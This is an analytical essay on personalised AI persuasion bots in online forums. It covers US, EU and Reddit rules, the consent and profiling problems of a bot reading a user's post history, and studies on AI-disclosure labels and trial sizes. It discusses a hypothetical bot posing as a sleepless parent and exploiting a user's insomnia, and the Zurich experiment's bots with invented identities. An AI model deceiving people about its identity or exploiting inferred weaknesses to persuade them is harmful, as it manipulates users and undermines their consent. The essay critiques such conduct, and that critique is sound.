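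State laws on bots are narrow too. California's 2018 law prohibits secretly using a bot to deceive someone in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It doesn't prohibit an undisclosed bot that calms quarrels, or one that argues about a council's road plan when no vote is involved. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that consumers might mistake for a human. Utah requires disclosure in consumer transactions when someone clearly asks, with stricter rules for some sensitive services. Broader laws would face challenges under the First Amendment, which gives political speech particularly strong protection.

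### Reddit's own rules

Reddit can prohibit a bot that the law allows. Its user agreement forbids collecting its content automatically without permission, and since November 2025 its Responsible Builder Policy has required developers to get approval before using its data interface. Its Public Content Policy restricts the use of public posts to identify people. Reddit also prohibits misleading impersonation and requires users to follow each forum's rules. The rules of r/ChangeMyView ban undisclosed AI.

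In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would label permitted automated accounts and ask suspicious accounts to confirm that a human runs them. A bot posing as a sleepless mother would therefore risk removal anywhere in the world. Breaking Reddit's rules isn't automatically a crime, but an operator in the EU who broke them would find it harder to argue that Sam should have expected that use of the data. Approval from Reddit or a forum's moderators wouldn't count as Sam's consent.

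### The four replies under EU law

The ambulance reply is clearly lawful if the bot discloses that it is an AI, links to a privacy notice and isn't part of a political campaign. The reply relies on a worry Sam raised in a public discussion of the road, so the operator can defend its use of the data without reading the rest of Sam's history.

Whether the open parenting reply is lawful is unsettled. The bot discloses what it is and what it has read, and having a child isn't sensitive information under the GDPR. But the operator has to show that it needed the parenting posts, and if it searched Sam's whole history to find them, it also collected the posts about insomnia. The operator's legal position would be stronger if it had read only the parenting forum. If a campaign sent this reply and the rules on political targeting applied, the reply would be unlawful without Sam's explicit consent.

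If Sam is given no notice of the profiling, the silent parenting reply is unlawful unless a research exception applies. If a suitable notice is one click away, the reply's legality is as unsettled as the open version's, even though Sam may never read the notice.

The fake-parent reply is clearly unlawful for a company. It hides that an AI is writing, which breaches Article 50 of the AI Act, and it uses Sam's sleeplessness to deceive Sam, which breaches the GDPR's fairness requirement. Regulators can fine the operator under both laws without proving that the reply caused significant harm.

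## What would an acceptable personalised bot look like?

Cima and colleagues list safeguards for using such a bot on real people. The operator should disclose the use of AI, limit profiling, audit the output for bias and manipulation, and have people review the replies. Users and whole communities should be able to contest the bot's interventions or opt out of them. These safeguards are sensible, but Cima and colleagues don't explain how to put them into practice or what to do when they conflict. For example, a reviewer has to read Sam's history to check how the bot used it, which exposes Sam to another stranger.

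### What the bot may read

It is easiest to defend using information that Sam provides for the purpose. A bot could ask, "What worries you most about the closure?" and respond to the answer. Tailoring a reply to stated reasons is also the most promising kind of tailoring, and it requires no guesswork. However, Sam may ignore the question, and the answer could be misused. Rahman and colleagues point out that people's initial positions reveal whose views have the most room to change, which is useful to a persuader. The bot should therefore ask only about the dispute and use the answer only in that conversation.

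An operator shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as consent. In a five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, one assistant used answers from a survey that the researchers had presented as an eligibility check. Participants found it no creepier than an assistant that had no information about them, but they had never agreed to that use of their answers. After the first session, people were also less inclined to take advice from either personalised assistant, even though the one with memory had nothing stored yet, so the instructions to personalise may have put them off more than the data did.

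A bot that reads only the thread can see that Sam hasn't answered a question. Sam expects people to reply to what is in the thread, and anyone can check the bot's reply against it. The bot would miss some useful facts, such as a recent bereavement or a long record of insults. But moderators can check for a record of insults by counting the comments they have removed, without having a model read Sam's posts about sleep.

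An operator who still wants the history could exclude forums about health, debt and other sensitive subjects. Software can easily do this before any text reaches the model. But people also mention illnesses in football forums, and no list of sensitive forums will be complete. A list of permitted forums is safer. For Sam, it might contain only the local politics forum.

If the operator discards the profile after the reply, nobody can steal it, sell it or reuse it for another purpose, but the operator also has nothing to show Sam or an auditor if the reply turns out to be offensive. The operator could delete the model's conclusions about Sam at once and wait a few weeks before deleting the links to the posts the bot used. It would also need a permanent list of accounts that have asked the bot to leave them alone. But deleting the profile achieves little if the bot has already written "I know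 money is tight" in a public thread.

### What the bot may say

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* argues that tailored messages come close to manipulation when they target inferred weaknesses, such as a specific anxiety. A ban on such appeals would rule out the fake-parent reply, which arrives when Sam is exhausted. The silent parenting reply would remain a borderline case.

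Knowing about a weakness can also help a bot be considerate. A bot that knew about Sam's insomnia could wait until morning to reply. But it wouldn't need a profile to do the same for everyone who posts at three in the morning, although the delay would make some replies too late to calm the quarrel. The operator could therefore prohibit the bot from using a weakness to press harder, and look for general rules that protect vulnerable people without identifying them.

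### Whose permission it needs

Profiling only people who opt in means nobody is profiled against their will, but the people who most need calming may be the least likely to agree, as the 12% response to Foote and colleagues' invitations suggests. An opt-out system reaches many more people but protects only those who know about it. Most would learn of the bot from its first reply, after it had read their history.

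The operator could let the bot reply to the thread unless Sam opts out, but let it read Sam's history only if Sam opts in. The bot's first reply could offer Sam that choice. Few people would probably opt in, but those who did would know what they had agreed to.

Sam can't consent for the other members of the forum, who may not want to argue alongside a bot. The moderators can decide whether to admit it, although they are usually unelected and may overlook a minority of members. If a forum's members enjoy abuse, its moderators will probably refuse, and the platform would then have to rely on its ordinary rules. Permission from the politics forum also doesn't cover what Sam wrote in the debt forum, whose members have more to lose from profiling. A bot that draws on four forums would need agreement from all four, as well as from Sam.

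### Review and appeal

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that software misses. Cima and colleagues found false statements among their model's replies that their automatic checks for failed replies could not detect. But review works only if reviewers know what to reject. In the Zurich experiment, a researcher checked every comment, and the invented identities still got through.

Review also brings back the workload that made people want to automate counterspeech. An operator could review every reply during a trial, and afterwards a random sample plus any reply that mentions a personal fact. Replies based only on the thread are quicker to check, and the reviewer doesn't have to see anything about Sam from outside it.

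Although a polite comment isn't a punishment, Sam might still want to appeal against it by asking the bot to delete a reply that reveals something private, correct a false assumption or stop replying. Rahman and colleagues call for "contestable personalization", in which people can inspect, remove or counter the use of their data before a system uses it to argue for an outcome.

These controls need to be in the conversation itself. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested a chatbot that put personalised adverts in its replies. Very few people clicked on the notice explaining the advertising, but more asked the chatbot why it was showing adverts or told it to stop. The GPT-3.5 version struggled to comply, while the GPT-4o version usually put the user's request first. If Sam writes "leave me alone", ordinary software should enforce the request so that stopping doesn't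 depend on the model's judgement.

### Disclosing that the speaker is an AI

People who already know they are talking to an AI don't seem any harder to persuade when a label confirms it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

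Labels also made little difference to how persuasive written messages were, although it was less obvious that an AI had written them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written it. Labelling it as AI-written changed its effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and didn't significantly change how accurate people thought it was.

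The result may differ when the alternative is a bot that passes for human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Belief fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and by nearly 13 among those who believed it was a person. People also saw the labelled AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The true difference in persuasion may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human and who may have been harder to persuade.

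*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no such gap, but it compared an AI with an "expert", and only 45% of the people who supposedly talked to the expert clearly described a human. People may also be warier of AI when the subject is health. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people trusted a text less when told that an AI had written it.

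### Disclosing the aim to persuade

Telling people what the bot is trying to do has a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. Support rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. People in this group also found the conversation more manipulative, rated the chatbot 5 points colder and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but they were not significantly angrier.

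In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short general warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced opinion change by an average of 48% in relative terms and about 2 points in absolute terms. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear difference. Trust in generative AI overall did not fall significantly.

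Disclosing the aim doesn't always protect people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot that was promoting a random fifth of the catalogue. Of those who weren't warned, 61.2% chose a promoted book. Of those who saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% did, which was not a significant reduction. This may be because people choosing between unfamiliar books have less reason to resist than people defending a political opinion. Stating the aim made no clear difference in the *Just the Facts* dialogues either.

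### Disclosing the use of personal data

Warnings about tailoring have had little effect on how persuasive people find a message. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed political adverts to 1,767 people across three studies. Some adverts suited the participant's personality, and half of those came with a pop-up warning that someone had probably tailored the advert to them. People rated the tailored adverts more persuasive than the others, with or without the warning. These results are only ratings of persuasiveness, and the adverts matched a single trait, openness to experience, which is less intimate than debt or insomnia.

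People react more strongly when they discover tailoring inside a conversation. Tang and colleagues' chatbot inferred each user's interests and personality from their messages and chose adverts to match. Even when its replies carried an advertising notice, 49% of people noticed no adverts. People rated the replies without the notice as more credible and helpful than those of a chatbot with no adverts, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when the notice appeared. One person who opened the notice and saw their inferred profile called it creepy and partly wrong. The notice revealed both the advertising and the profiling, so the study can't show which people minded more.

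A general notice also doesn't tell people which replies their data influenced. In *Sensed but Not Told*, participants had two conversations with the chatbot after the disclosure. The chatbot received no bodily signals in one of them, although participants believed that it did. The paper recommends letting people inspect how a system adapts to them and offering a mode that really doesn't use the data. A bot could link to the old post it relied on and show Sam the reply it would have written without that post.

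An honest bot on Reddit would have to tell the person that it has read their old comments, and none of these experiments tested that disclosure.

### Does an honest bot persuade less?

Disclosure often makes a bot less persuasive, at least on political questions, but it doesn't necessarily make the bot useless. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment still moved opinion by 6.3 points after revealing its instructions. Participants could read that those instructions told it to conceal its aim, so a bot with nothing to hide might lose less of its effect.

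Some of the lost persuasion depended on people not knowing that the speaker had an agenda, so losing it matters little. The rest is a real loss, because a warning that makes people suspicious of everything an AI writes will also make them doubt true and useful statements. Orchinik and Rand accept that future warnings should help people tell accurate AI from manipulative AI, and they didn't test their warning on persuasion for a good cause. Disclosure should matter less for a bot that only asks Sam to stop insulting people, because the request makes the aim obvious.

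Disclosure is a particular problem for profiling, since its benefit is so small. In the largest experiments, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. If telling people about the profiling made the message just 5% less persuasive, the gain would disappear:

0.43 / (8.5 + 0.43) ≈ 0.048

A bot that uses only the thread has no profiling to confess.

### Testing whether profiling earns its cost

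An operator can test whether Sam's history helps by randomly assigning users to get a generic reply, a reply based on the thread, or a reply based on the thread and the user's history. The difference between the last two groups shows what the history adds. The same model should write all the replies, at about the same length, and each should carry the disclosures it would carry in normal use, so that the result includes any harm from telling people about the profiling. The operator should also count everyone it assigned, including people who delete their posts, because the Zurich team's results are hard to interpret with those people left out.

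The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the gain and on how much people's opinions vary. Suppose the gain is 0.43 points and the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 0.43² ≈ 19,000 people

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. Larger gains are much easier to detect.

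| True gain from the history (points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 19,000 |
| 1 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 880 |
| 3 | 390 |

A standard deviation of 15 is, if anything, too low. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, changes in belief among people who knew they were talking to an AI had a standard deviation of 16.65, which would raise the first figure to about 23,500. Gallegos and colleagues planned for 500 people per label to detect a difference of 3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 17.

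Three groups of 19,000 make 57,000 people, so if 12% of those invited took part, the operator would have to invite nearly half a million. A platform could do that, but the moderators of a town's politics forum couldn't. Many operators therefore couldn't show that the profile helped, even if it did.

An operator should not profile people indefinitely just because a small trial failed to rule out a benefit. It should decide in advance what gain would justify reading their histories. If that gain is 2 points, a trial with 880 people in each group is feasible, and the operator should stop profiling if the trial finds no clear gain. This rule favours large companies, which can afford trials big enough to detect tiny benefits. But a gain of 0.43 points may not be worth the intrusion, even if a company can prove it exists.

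The trial also requires profiling people before anyone knows whether it is worthwhile. An operator can limit this by first comparing generic replies with thread-based ones, then testing history-based replies only on volunteers. Volunteers may react better than other people, so a disappointing result among them would be a strong reason to stop.

### Who should decide on the aim?

A bot could have all these safeguards and still have an objectionable goal. Someone has to decide whether it should calm Sam, correct a false belief about ambulances or win support for the closure.

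The platform has the most data and can enforce its decisions, but it also has a commercial interest. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of people who used the persuasive chatbot chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with promoted books near the top. A company that can influence people this much has a reason to extend a bot's job from keeping discussions civil to serving advertisers.

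Moderators know their forum's norms, and members who dislike their decisions can leave the forum more easily than a platform or a town. Moderators therefore have a good claim to set aims about conduct, such as reducing insults, but not to decide what members should think about a road.

Public bodies answer to voters or elected officials and may have a duty to inform people, for instance about a vaccine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect governments to find chatbots attractive for building support, but warn that people may turn against the sender when they learn of the aim. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. A council that used a bot to promote its own road plan would risk both reactions. It would also use public money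 to influence the residents who are supposed to hold it to account.

Sam could also set the goal, for example by asking an assistant to step in before Sam posts something angry at night. This is the strongest case for using a personal history, because Sam chooses the goal, benefits from it and can revise it. But it depends on Sam wanting to change, and the neighbour Sam insulted also has an interest in whether Sam does.

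Who sets the bot's aim should therefore depend on what the bot is trying to change. Moderators can set aims about behaviour in their own forum, and the bot can pursue them using the thread. Sam should decide any aim that involves his or her own habits or private life. On a contested question such as the road, nobody should have a bot push residents towards one answer unprompted. A bot could still correct a factual error about ambulances, provided it corrects errors on both sides.
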